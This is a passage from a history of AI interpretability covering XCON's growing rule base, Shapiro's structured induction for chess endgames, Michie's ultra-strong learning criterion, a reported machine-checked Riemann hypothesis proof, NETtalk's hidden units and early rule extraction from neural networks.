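Digital let customers choose the parts of their VAX computers, so most orders were one of a kind. Somebody had to add whatever the customer had forgotten and decide where about 90 components would go. Digital had tried several times to automate the job with conventional programs and failed. In December 1978, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University started work on a rule-based program that he called R1 and Digital later renamed XCON.

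McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes OPS, the language he used. A working memory holds descriptions of the order and of the layout so far. On each cycle, OPS matches every rule against this memory, chooses one of the rules whose conditions are all true, and carries out its action. The action changes the memory, so different rules may match on the next cycle.

OPS chooses among matching rules by general policies that aren't written in any of the rules. If two rules match and one uses all the facts the other does and more, OPS picks the one that uses more, on the assumption that somebody wrote it for that special case. *Pattern-directed Inference Systems*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Hamburg, describes further policies for rule systems of this kind, such as preferring rules that use the newest facts and not applying the same rule to the same facts twice.

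An invented example shows what these policies can do. A cabinet has two free slots, and the program has three rules:

1. If a board is waiting and a slot is free, put the board in the slot.
2. If a board is waiting and no slot is free, add a cabinet.
3. If no board is waiting, print the layout.

An order contains a printer, a disk controller board and a terminal board, and the terminal board was the last to enter memory. Rule 1 places the terminal board, then the disk controller, and Rule 3 prints a layout with one cabinet. Rule 2 never fires. Now an engineer points out that the printer's cable needs space, and a programmer adds a fourth rule:

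4. If a terminal board is waiting, a slot is free and the order includes a printer, put the board in the slot and reserve the next slot for the cable.

Rule 4 uses the same facts as Rule 1 plus the printer, so it fires first and fills the cabinet. The disk controller still has to be placed, so Rule 2 fires and the customer gets a second cabinet. The programmer did not change Rule 2 and may never have read it.

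If the disk controller enters memory last, Rule 1 places it in the first slot, Rule 4 puts the terminal board in the second, and no slot remains for the cable. An obvious repair, making Rule 4 require two free slots, fails because Rule 1 requires only one and places the terminal board anyway, so the cable still has no slot. All four rules are easy to read, but a person has to run them to find this out.

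McDermott avoided some of this trouble by grouping XCON's rules by subtask, so that rules for different stages of the work did not compete. He also reported that it often made no difference which of the matching rules went first. An average XCON cycle therefore caused less trouble than the example suggests. But a typical order took about a thousand steps, with an average of three possible paths at each.

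### From 250 rules to 6,200

The first version of XCON configured simple orders correctly, and McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had three times as many rules, since handling special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Experts could not list these exceptions in advance and noticed what was missing only when they saw a faulty layout.

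The early counts below are McDermott's. Those for 1982 and 1983 originate in a 1984 retrospective he wrote with Judith Bachant of Digital, which KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune* summarizes. The last count comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules (approximate) |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 |
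| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1982 | 2,000 |
| November 1983 | 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

About half of XCON's rules changed every year, according to Soloway and colleagues. With 6,200 rules, that is about a dozen every working day.

In the autumn of 1979, six experts checked XCON's layouts for 50 recent orders, spending eight hours on the first and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all but two of which concerned details that Digital's human configurers did not work out. The company began using the program regularly in January 1980 and expected it would soon get at least 90 percent of orders right. But the 50 orders had been too small a sample of what customers might ask for, and from May to December factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules,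 errors in the data people had typed in, and confusion among the staff filing the reports. Only the first three were errors in XCON itself, so it was wrong on roughly a quarter of orders.

XCON improved a lot as it grew. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon*. The page also gives an estimate that the program was saving Digital $25 million a year. Minsky predicted that such a program could become more effective while its programmers lost track of it, and so far he appears to have been right, at least about effectiveness.

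### What two rewrites uncovered

The dip in the number of rules in 1980 is the best evidence of how well anyone understood them. McDermott and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon spent about four months of labor rewriting the program in a newer version of OPS. They dropped about 100 rules that tested whether a goal had been reached, which turned out to be unnecessary, and another 50 that the new language made redundant. They cut 150 more by removing duplicates, replacing several special rules with a general one, and simplifying roundabout methods. They also added about 50 rules for new abilities and for work that ordinary code had done before.

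McDermott had written most of the old version himself within the previous year, and the size of the reduction surprised him. He concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to make a rule base "convoluted" and harder for its maintainers to understand. In the same article, he praised rules for making additions so easy. When a factory wanted XCON to handle incomplete orders differently, or to follow special guidelines for a large customer, programmers could add the ability with almost no change to the existing rules. The two observations are consistent, because someone who can add rules without reading the existing ones has little reason to read them.

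By the middle of the decade, XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Its engineers considered building a tool to help collect new rules, but found they did not understand the program's task well enough to design one. Digital then developed RIME, a method and language for rewriting the rules. The name refers to making explicit what R1 had left implicit.

R1 had left the purpose of each rule implicit, among other things. For example, some rules in the first version marked the end of a subtask. OPS applied rules with more specific conditions first, so McDermott gave these rules conditions general enough that they always ran last. A reader could not see this from the text of such a rule, much as a reader of MYCIN's rules could not see why their conditions came in a particular order. Under RIME, programmers divided a task into stages and declared whether each rule proposed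 a next step, rejected one, chose among those that remained, or carried out the choice. Maintainers could then look for a rule by its purpose and had less need to work out what OPS would do with it.

While Digital was still writing the new version, Soloway and colleagues assessed whether it would be easier to maintain. Their study therefore can't settle how the program held up after years of daily changes. Other researchers made a similar diagnosis. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* proposes a rule system that replaces hidden policies for choosing between rules with explicit control, to make the rules more predictable.

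### Opaque or only expensive

Digital's maintainers could read XCON's rules. Some of the people Digital hired in 1980 had almost no programming experience, but after about three months of practice with the language they could correct and extend the program. When a factory reported a bad layout, an engineer named Vaidis Mongirdas determined whether XCON was wrong and traced the cause. XCON was transparent in the sense that competent people could, with work, explain why it did what it did.

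Understanding the whole program was much harder. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so the company split the rules into modules and let maintainers specialize. A specialist could know one module well and still not foresee how a change would affect the rest of the program. Weizenbaum was right that nobody would fully understand such a program, but wrong that people could only add to it. McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon rewrote XCON in 1980, and Digital later changed half the rules every year and rewrote the program again using RIME.

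Much of the expense arose because Digital kept changing its products. Wright and colleagues had the same problem at AT&T, where some telephone equipment changed nearly as fast. They wrote most of the knowledge in their configurator, PROSE, as facts about the products. For instance, two types of circuit pack share the seven slots in one kind of shelf, so together they can't number more than seven. This is true whatever the program has just done. The language also checked new statements against old ones and flagged contradictions. The team reported that engineers and business staff could follow the statements with a little help.

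PROSE suggests that XCON was hard to follow because a rule's effect depended on when it fired, and that rapid change alone need not make a program hard to follow. But the comparison is uneven, because AT&T's team was judging its own work, and its first product came in thirteen types of equipment bay, while XCON had 5,500 component descriptions by late 1983.

Another technique, Ripple-Down Rules, limits the interactions between rules directly. When the program gets a case wrong, an expert adds a rule as an exception to the one that gave the wrong answer, so the new rule can affect only cases that reach that point. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) uses activity logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that sells such systems, to show that specialists in the subject added knowledge for years while the systems were in use. To make a correction, they had to understand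 the case and the rule that had failed, but didn't have to read the rest of the program.

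## Chess endgame programs that were correct but incomprehensible

People wrote the rules in MYCIN and XCON, and it was slow work. In his Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, Shapiro (1983) put adequate progress at one working rule per person per day. The obvious remedy was to have machines work out rules from examples. Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh group, favored this but worried that a machine might learn something true and useful in a form that no person could use.

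The group drew one of its warnings from the Hoogovens steelworks, where the output of the hot strip mill fell sharply in 1975 after engineers installed an advanced automatic control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand how the system made decisions, so they stood back until something was plainly going wrong and then stepped in too late. The mill became less productive than plants with older controls.

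Michie's group studied the problem in chess endgames. With only three or four pieces on the board, a computer can solve every position exactly, and researchers can then test whether anyone can use the solutions.

### Solving an ending backward

An endgame table lists every legal arrangement of a few pieces, along with the result if both sides play perfectly. To build one, a program starts from the positions in which Black is checkmated. It then finds every position from which White can reach one of these in one move, and records those positions as wins for White.

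Positions with Black to move take more work, because Black loses only if every legal move leads to a win for White. The program gives each of these positions a counter that starts at the number of legal moves, and subtracts one whenever it finds that a move leads to a win for White. When the counter reaches zero, the program marks the position as lost for Black. It then steps back again, and stops when a full pass marks nothing new. White can't force a win from any position that is still unmarked.

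In the endgame of king and pawn against king, the program can work backward from positions in which the pawn safely promotes to a queen or rook. The longest win takes 19 moves by each side. With about seven choices per turn, an exhaustive forward search would examine 7³⁸ positions, or roughly 10³². Shapiro estimates that working backward takes about 7.6 million steps.

The finished table gives perfect play but no reasons for it. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed a table for two bishops against a knight. Michie's group had A. J. Roycroft, a leading scholar of chess endings, study that ending and then tested him on it. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) report in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that he could master only part of it.

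They then tried two bishops against a queen, an ending with about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest lines of perfect play and asked them to divide it into phases, as a teacher would. Three replied, and all asked the researchers to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed the grandmasters. The ten who didn't reply may just have been busy, so Roycroft's result is better evidence, although he was only one player.

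Chess experts had written down little of what they knew, even about easier endings. Shapiro found that manuals gave only vague rules for king and pawn against king, an ending any master plays correctly. He found no written guidance for the harder ending he studied.

### The human window

A program can play king and pawn against king perfectly in two ways. It can store little more than the rules of chess and search forward, which takes an impossible amount of calculation. Or it can store the result for each of the 83,622 legal positions with Black to move and look up the answer, which takes almost no calculation but far more memory than a person could devote to one ending. Michie called the range between these extremes the "human window". A method falls inside it if a person can remember what it requires and do the calculation in their head. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human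 Window* analyzes the window as a trade-off between time and space.

A few chess ideas fall inside the window, such as the "square of the pawn". This is an imaginary square with one side running from the pawn to the far edge of the board. If the Black king can't step into the square on its next move, it can't catch the pawn. The player remembers one pattern and does a little visual work instead of a long calculation. The pattern doesn't settle every position, though, because the White king may get in the way of either piece.

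So a correct program can fall outside the window on either side. Michie wanted machines to produce knowledge that fell inside it, and he and Hayes-Michie wrote that automating tasks such as air traffic control would be dangerous without such knowledge.

### Quinlan's trees

Ross Quinlan's program ID3 learned decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in a verdict. In later decades, researchers often recommended small ones as a readable alternative to neural networks. Shapiro gives the example of a tree for deciding whether to use an umbrella. If the weather is dry or blustery, the umbrella stays closed. If it is wet, the next test is whether you are sheltered and, if you aren't, whether you are already soaked. You use the umbrella only if you are neither.

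ID3 needed a list of attributes (such as the weather) and a set of examples with known answers. It chose an attribute that separated the answers well, split the examples by it, and repeated this on each group until every group had a single answer, forming a decision tree. To save work, it grew its first tree from a small sample, checked the tree against all the other examples, added some of the ones the tree got wrong to the sample, and grew a new tree, repeating this until the tree made no mistakes. When the examples covered every possible case, the final tree was sure to be right.

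Quinlan applied the program to king and rook against king and knight, where it learned to recognize positions lost within two or three moves, counting each side's moves separately. Shapiro reports that Quinlan's machine-made rules ran five times faster than the best rules people had written. But he writes that past work on learning rules from examples had tended to produce rules "opaque to the user".

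Shapiro grew trees of this kind himself for comparison. For king and pawn against king, he gave Quinlan's program, ID3, just over 30 attributes, which reduced the 83,622 positions to 2,412 distinct descriptions. ID3 needed only 304 of these as examples to grow a tree that classified every position correctly. Shapiro's harder ending was king and pawn against king and rook, with White to move and the pawn one step from promotion. His attributes reduced its 209,718 legal positions to 3,196 descriptions. ID3 needed 175 examples, and 50 correct trees averaged 95.6 nodes, counting both tests and verdicts.

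These trees were symbolic AI. Every test in them had a name and referred to something on the board that a chess player could check. But ID3 chose the tests and examples by statistics, in an order unrelated to how a player thinks about the ending, and Shapiro found that few of the examples meant anything to an expert. Someone else's decision table for king and pawn against king had 48 rules, about a tenth as many as MYCIN, but Shapiro described it as "completely opaque to human inspection, even though correct and highly effective".

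### Shapiro's structured induction

Shapiro solved this by having people define the sub-concepts first. In structured induction, an expert breaks the problem into smaller questions, then breaks those down until a programmer can write code to answer each one. The learning program then builds a small tree for each question from the expert's examples, starting at the bottom. Each finished tree gets a name and serves as a single test in the tree above it. Shapiro allowed no more than seven attributes in a tree.

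For the rook ending, he reasoned that White should win by promoting the pawn unless something delayed the promotion. The top tree tests five conditions in order and stops at the first one that is true.

| Question | Verdict if yes | Positions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | Won | 21,391 |
| Does Black have a simple way to delay the promotion? | Not won | 43,663 |
| Does a Black piece control the promotion square? | Not won | 36,081 |
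| Is White in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
| Does Black have a good delayed skewer? | Not won | 101 |
| None of these | Won | 108,434 |

In a skewer, the rook checks the king along a line, and when the king moves away, the rook captures the piece behind it. The second question has its own tree, which separates delays caused by a threat of checkmate, a king on the promotion square, a check, a double attack and a hidden check.

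The full solution had nine trees with 108 nodes in total, slightly more than the average unreadable tree. It was easier to follow because each tree was short and nearly all its tests either classified the position or passed it on to the next test. The single large trees took only about 15 percent less time to run. The structured version also needed only 61 examples instead of 175.

Shapiro then measured how much the structure contributed. He gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the expert's breakdown of the problem and grew 66 trees. On average they classified 72 percent of positions correctly, compared with 62 percent for calling every position a win. Using information theory, he estimated that the human-supplied structure accounted for 84 percent of the solution's power to classify positions. The program was readable largely because people had supplied most of its knowledge. This reliance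 on people limits the method, because nobody knows what the sub-concepts should be for an ending like two bishops against a queen.

As it ran, the program could print each question and its answer, much like MYCIN's rule trace. When a complete table for the ending became available, it showed that the nearly finished rules were wrong about 15 of the 209,718 positions. Shapiro used the printed answers to correct all 15 in under two hours. The comparison also exposed a mistake in the table. Its programmers had assumed that White could always avoid stalemate by promoting to a rook instead of a queen, but this fails in one position.

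The program could classify a position correctly for the wrong reason, which its scores did not show. Shapiro's experts had supplied a test for whether White was in checkmate, but ID3 left it out because other tests happened to cover the same positions. In one of these, White's king is in checkmate on the promotion square, and the program classified the position as not won because a king on that square delays the pawn. The classification was correct and the printout accurately showed how the program had reached it, but no chess player would accept the reason. Shapiro thought it vital for the program to classify positions "for the correct reasons", and suggested letting experts require the program to include certain tests.

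Nobody tested whether other people could use the result. Shapiro turned the rules into an English manual and wrote that it could plainly have value as a teaching aid, but he rated how well people could understand the different kinds of trees himself. He did report that he had known nothing about the ending when he started and could later discuss it on equal terms with Danny Kopec, an American master who helped with the examples.

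### Teaching people as the test

In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbols. The ultra-strong criterion also requires the system to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the data on their own.

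Quinlan's incomprehensible trees meet the strong criterion, so that criterion does not guarantee that people can understand what a program has learned. The ultra-strong criterion measures what people can do after seeing a rule, instead of relying on an expert's opinion that the rule looks clear. Michie's group had already tried something similar, using learned rules to teach children elementary algebra, and reported positive results from a pilot. But the field did not adopt this approach. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues point out in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition of machine learning mentions only predictive accuracy.

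In the 1980s Stephen Muggleton had worked with Michie on programs that invented their own sub-concepts, a task Shapiro had left to people. In 2018 he and his colleagues published what they described as the first experimental demonstration of the ultra-strong criterion. Their learning system produced short logic programs that defined relations. Participants could not work out one relation from examples, but they could apply it correctly after reading the machine's definition. In another experiment, people found programs harder to understand when the sub-concepts had arbitrary labels instead of meaningful names. This is a problem for the automation Michie wanted, because a machine that invents a useful sub-concept has no meaningful name for it. The definitions were also very short, so the result doesn't show that people could learn from a program the size of Shapiro's.

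A more ambitious attempt involved AlphaZero, a DeepMind program with no symbolic rules to show anyone. It combines a neural network with search, learned chess by playing against itself without studying human games, and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers looked in the network for ideas that human players might not have. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a list of numbers, most of them zero. The further the network's activity for a position pointed in that direction, the more of the concept the position contained.

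The researchers kept a candidate concept only if they could teach it to another AI system by training that system on positions that strongly showed the concept. They also compared the patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games with those in human games, and dropped concepts that the human games could account for.

Four of the world's top grandmasters then solved a set of chess puzzles to establish a baseline, studied positions that illustrated the concepts, along with the moves AlphaZero chose, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better than their baseline. Their study time was fixed, so the results may understate what they could have learned.

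Michie and Hayes-Michie had observed that human experts mostly teach apprentices through well-chosen examples, because they can't put their skill into words. The four grandmasters in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* learned from AlphaZero in the same way. But four players are a very small sample, and because they were compared with their own earlier scores, ordinary practice may explain some of the improvement. The ultra-strong criterion requires a comparison with people who study the data without the machine's help. A player can also get better at choosing moves without being able to state the concept, so the paper is stronger evidence that people can learn from an opaque system than that they can understand it.

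### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics now has its own version of the endgame table. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

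A shorter version, 76,000 lines long, followed on November 25. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). At ten seconds a line, a person working full-time would need more than 23 years to read the first version and about five weeks to read the second.

Both versions establish that the hypothesis is true. Someone who trusts the checker needs to read only the definitions and the final statement to know what Alpöge and Claude proved, but learning why it is true takes more work. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

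Cutting the proof to less than half a percent of its original length makes it possible to read, but length may not be a good measure of understanding, since Shapiro's readable solution was longer than the unreadable one. To understand the proof, mathematicians would also need to find and name its intermediate ideas. Michie would then test whether people who had studied it could solve related problems that they couldn't solve before.

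## NETtalk and the first attempts to read trained neural networks

Shapiro and Samuel had both relied on people to supply the concepts their programs used. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, introduced a wide audience to a method that let a program form its own concepts. The method, backpropagation, is a procedure for training networks with hidden units. The features it produced had no names, so researchers had to work out afterward what they were.

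### How backpropagation gives hidden units their roles

Training starts from small random weights. The computer runs the examples through the network and compares the outputs with the correct ones. The total error, E, is half the sum of the squared differences. The procedure then calculates how E would change if each weight rose slightly, and changes the weight by

Δw = −ε × ∂E/∂w,

where ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error rises with that weight, and ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. A weight falls if raising it would make the error worse, and rises if raising it would help.

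Nobody can say what the correct activity of a hidden unit is, so backpropagation works backward from the outputs. If an output was too high and a hidden unit fed it through a positive weight, the error would have been smaller if the unit had been less active. Backpropagation adds up these effects over all the outputs the unit feeds and uses the total to adjust the weights coming into the unit. Over many rounds, the unit comes to detect whatever helps reduce the error.

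A person can sometimes read a trained network completely. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six on-or-off signals was the same from either end. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, each hidden unit had equal and opposite weights for signals in mirrored positions. The weighted signals from a symmetrical row therefore canceled out and left both hidden units off, which let the output come on. The three weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other row could cancel. The researchers, who had not designed this solution, called it elegant.

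### The family-tree network

Geoffrey Hinton, then at Carnegie Mellon, produced the most encouraging early example. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), he invented two families of twelve people, one English and one Italian, with identically shaped family trees. The trees contained 104 instances of relationships such as father, aunt and nephew. Given the inputs "Colin" and "aunt", for example, his network had to turn on the output units for Colin's two aunts.

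Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed that two people were siblings or that both were Italian. The 24 person units fed into only six hidden units, forcing the network to represent each person with six numbers. Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 instances and then looked at the weights.

One of the six units mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of the six encoded a person's sex. Hinton thought this was probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), and one of the hidden units for relationships encoded the answer's sex.

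He trained the network twice from different random weights. It got all four of the remaining instances right in one run and three in the other. In the four test cases he displayed, the network also slightly activated the matching person in the other family. This supports his reading of the weights, because most of the hidden units didn't encode nationality and would have represented the two people in nearly the same way.

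Hinton tried to make the network readable. After each adjustment he shrank every weight by 0.2 percent, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. Without this "weight decay", training took 573 sweeps to bring the error close to zero; he ran the version with decay for 1,500. Weight decay also sometimes made the network harder to read, by splitting one job between two units with similar weights of half the size. This happened because weight decay favors a small sum of squared weights, and two weights of ½w have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of w.

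Hinton had also made up the families, so he knew about their generations and branches before he looked and could recognize them in the weights. He compared the network's search for features to the way chemists arrived at terms like "acid" and "salt", which allowed them to state laws. But he added that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made of a very large number of statistical "laws" that took a lot of computation to apply.

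### A network that learned to read aloud

English spelling was a harder test because its patterns have exceptions. The "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have". DECtalk, a commercial speech system from Digital, the company that used XCON, applied pronunciation rules and kept a large table of exceptions. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) described NETtalk, which used neither. Terrence Sejnowski was a biophysicist at Johns Hopkins, and Charles Rosenberg worked at Princeton's Cognitive Science Laboratory.

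NETtalk took seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one, using the other six as context. It then moved along by one letter and repeated the process. DECtalk's speech hardware could play the resulting string of sounds. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 input units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. The network had 18,629 adjustable numbers.

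The first training text was 1,024 words of recorded speech from a child in first grade. NETtalk learned early to tell vowels from consonants, but it still used the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, so its output sounded like babbling. Next it learned the breaks between words. After ten passes through the text, people could understand its speech, and after 50 it got 95 percent of the sounds right. It got 78 percent right on the next 439 words from the same child, which it had not trained on.

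Larger training sets helped. Rosenberg trained a later version of the network on about 16,000 dictionary words, and it got 90 percent of the sounds right in 1,000 new words. But it got every sound right in only 49 percent of those words.

NETtalk had clearly found regularities in English pronunciation and had not just stored words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random errors to the weights to see how precise they needed to be, and estimated that four bits per weight were enough. The network could therefore be stored in about 80,000 bits, while the 20,012-word dictionary they used took nearly two million. The two researchers set out to find how the weights encoded these regularities.

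### Distributed representation

The hidden units were hard to interpret one at a time because the network used distributed representations. In a book chapter written with two colleagues, Hinton (1986) defined these as representations in which a pattern over many units stands for each thing and each unit helps represent many things.

NETtalk's output layer represented each sound as a pattern of active units. Most of these units stood for features of speech, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate (voicing) or whether the lips close. The sounds "b" and "p" both turned on the units for closed lips and for a stopped flow of air, but "b" also turned on the unit for voicing, as did "d", "g", "z" and many others. No single unit meant "b", but anyone with the list of features could decode the pattern, because people had chosen the features.

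The hidden layer had no such list. For any given letter about a fifth of the 80 hidden units were highly active. A few had an obvious role, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. (Researchers now use the term polysemantic neuron for a unit that responds to several things that seem unrelated.)

Distributed storage made NETtalk robust. Small random changes to all the weights had little effect, larger ones degraded its speech gradually, and it recovered from damage faster than it had first learned. No one connection or unit was essential. But distributed storage also made the network hard to read. A doctor using MYCIN could print Rule 543 to see how the program took steroids into account, but there was no place in NETtalk to look up how it pronounced "have".

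### What the cluster analysis showed

Sejnowski and Rosenberg then turned from single units to patterns of activity across all the hidden units. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k", they calculated the average activity of every hidden unit. This gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. They then used hierarchical clustering, a standard statistical method, to merge the most similar lists into groups, and those groups into larger ones, until everything was in a single tree.

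The vowels and the consonants formed two completely separate groups, which were the last to merge. Nobody had programmed this division into the hidden layer. The researchers repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights, and the trees were the same apart from some details. The networks' weights were completely different, and the researchers could not find units in different networks that had the same function. They concluded that anyone looking for stable properties of a network should study groups of units.

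The findings below the top division were less stable. In this first analysis, vowels grouped mainly by the letter that spelled them, while consonants grouped more by how similar they sounded. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, reported nearly the reverse, with vowels arranged by tongue position (front or back, high or low) and consonants mostly by letter.

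The two studies differed in several ways. Rosenberg's network had one output unit for each sound, while the earlier network's output units represented speech features. He also averaged over sounds rather than letter-sound pairs, and he measured similarity differently. The published results don't show whether the two networks were organized differently or the two methods picked out different aspects of similar networks.

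Rosenberg's network had received no information about the tongue, so he went back to the dictionary to find out where the vowel pattern came from. He found that vowels made with the tongue in similar positions have similar spellings. For example, the vowels of "beat" and "bit" are both high front vowels, and both often correspond to the letters "e" and "i". As far as he knew, no one had described this regularity in English before. The evidence covered only ten vowels, and it was strong for the tongue's front-to-back position but weak for its height.

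Even so, the analysis could not explain how NETtalk pronounced a particular word. The network learned to pronounce the soft "c" perfectly in its training words. An English teacher can explain that "c" sounds like "s" before "e", "i" or "y", but the cluster tree shows only the network's average activity when it gave "c" that sound, not how the next letter affected the "c" in "center". Rosenberg's separate study of the network's errors broadly matched his groups. The network mostly confused vowels with other vowels, especially those made with the tongue in similar positions. This shows which mistakes were likely, but not why the network made one in a particular word.

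He also asked whether NETtalk contained something like a set of rules and something like a list of exceptions, which speech engineers kept in separate places. The network had learned that the "f" in "of" sounds like "v", which happens in no other word, and it also generalized well to words it had not been trained on. But everything shared the same weights, so he could not tell by looking. Seven years later, *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (Bullinaria, 1994) applied four statistical methods to the hidden units of a newer network for the same task.

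### Whether there were rules to find

People who modeled thought with neural networks called their approach connectionism. Some of them argued that the absence of rules was a discovery. Paul Smolensky, of the University of Colorado, gave the most careful version of this argument in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He distinguished consciously following instructions from intuition, which he thought produced nearly all skilled performance. Rules stated in words suit science and law because different people can check and apply them, but he saw no reason why an individual expert's knowledge should take the same form.

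Smolensky argued that a symbolic program performs complicated operations on elements that, much like words, have simple meanings, while a unit in a network only adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result. If such simple operations are to produce complicated behavior, he reasoned, the meanings must be complicated, so an ordinary concept must correspond to a pattern over many units. In his view, the exact laws then apply to the units, and any description in terms of ordinary concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. He compared this to the relation between quantum and classical mechanics, where the older theory is a useful approximation to the newer one.

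If Smolensky was right, experts can't state the rules behind their judgments because no exact rules exist at that level, not because they are hiding or have forgotten them. The Dreyfus brothers had reached a similar view of expertise without a theory of networks. But Smolensky did not claim to have shown that minds work this way. He called the preference for networks a "hunch" and thought a serious test was at least a decade off. He said it would be a genuine defeat for his research program if the best networks turned out merely to carry out symbolic programs that described behavior exactly.

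In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that this is because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, and the mind processes thoughts according to how their parts are arranged. A network that stores each thought as a pattern without such parts could represent one thought but not the other. A designer could build a network that always represented both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn held that such a network would be a symbolic system running on unusual hardware.

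Hinton's family-tree network shows what worried them. It had one set of units for the person in the question and another for the person in the answer, so nothing built into the network connected "Colin" in the question with "Colin" in the answer. It could complete a fact only when given the first two terms. Hinton knew about both limitations. He wrote that a larger network could have filled in any missing term but would have learned more slowly, and he had proposed a separate mechanism for linking the different representations of one person.

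The dispute was about psychology, but it also affects whether anyone can read a trained network. If thought requires parts in an arrangement, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, then a network that reasons well must contain them in some form, and an investigator might find them. On Smolensky's view, the investigator will only ever find approximations. NETtalk could not settle the dispute, because turning letters into sounds requires little of this structure.

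Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, ranked "the Problem of Opacity" as the most serious limit on networks, and complained that many connectionists "seem positively to rejoice" in it. In 1967 he had been fairly cheerful about programs that none of their programmers fully understood. His complaint in 1990 was that the rest of the machine could not use what a network had learned. If a system can't separate the parts of its knowledge, it can't easily identify which part produced a success, or reuse that part elsewhere. He therefore expected large uniform networks to stop improving at some size unless they formed clear sub-concepts of their own.

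He left that size open, and said it might be large enough for every practical purpose. Networks have since grown enormously without running into an obvious wall, which counts against the prediction unless they have been forming such sub-concepts all along. Minsky also conceded that people often have to rely on judgments they can't analyze, and that symbols can be opaque too. One of his examples was a logical expression with four conditions, A, B, C and D:

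(A and B) or (A and C) or (A and D) or (B and C) or (B and D) or (C and D).

Every symbol is readable, but few readers will see at a glance that it just means "at least two of the four".

### Fitting rules to a trained network

That kind of statement, "at least M of these N conditions", became the main tool of rule extraction, the attempt to turn a trained network into rules or a decision tree. It suits networks because a unit that adds up several roughly equal weights and compares the total with a threshold is in effect counting how many conditions are met.

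Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin published a method in 1993 for extracting rules from a trained network. They began with rules that biologists had written for recognizing stretches of DNA, converted them into a network with a hidden unit for each intermediate conclusion, and trained it on examples to correct the rules' errors. They then sorted the weights entering each unit into groups of similar size, replaced every weight in a group with the group's average, and discarded groups that never affected the result. They could write what remained as "at least M of N" rules, which they reported were nearly as accurate as the network. As with Shapiro's chess trees, though, people had supplied much of the structure in advance, so the hidden units had names before training began.

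Mark Craven and Shavlik removed that requirement with TREPAN, which they presented in the mid-1990s. TREPAN never looks at the weights. It treats the network as something to question, and grows a decision tree that gives the same answers:

1. Replace the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers.
2. Choose the test that best separates those answers, and split the examples by it.
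3. If too few examples reach a branch, make up new inputs that fit that branch and ask the network about them.
4. Extend whichever branch would most improve the match with the network, and stop when the tree reaches a size limit.

Quinlan's ID3 had fewer examples to work with at each new branch of its tree. TREPAN avoided this shortage by generating new inputs and labeling them with the trained network's outputs.

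Craven and Shavlik measured the match by fidelity:

fidelity = (test inputs on which the tree and the network agree) / (all test inputs).

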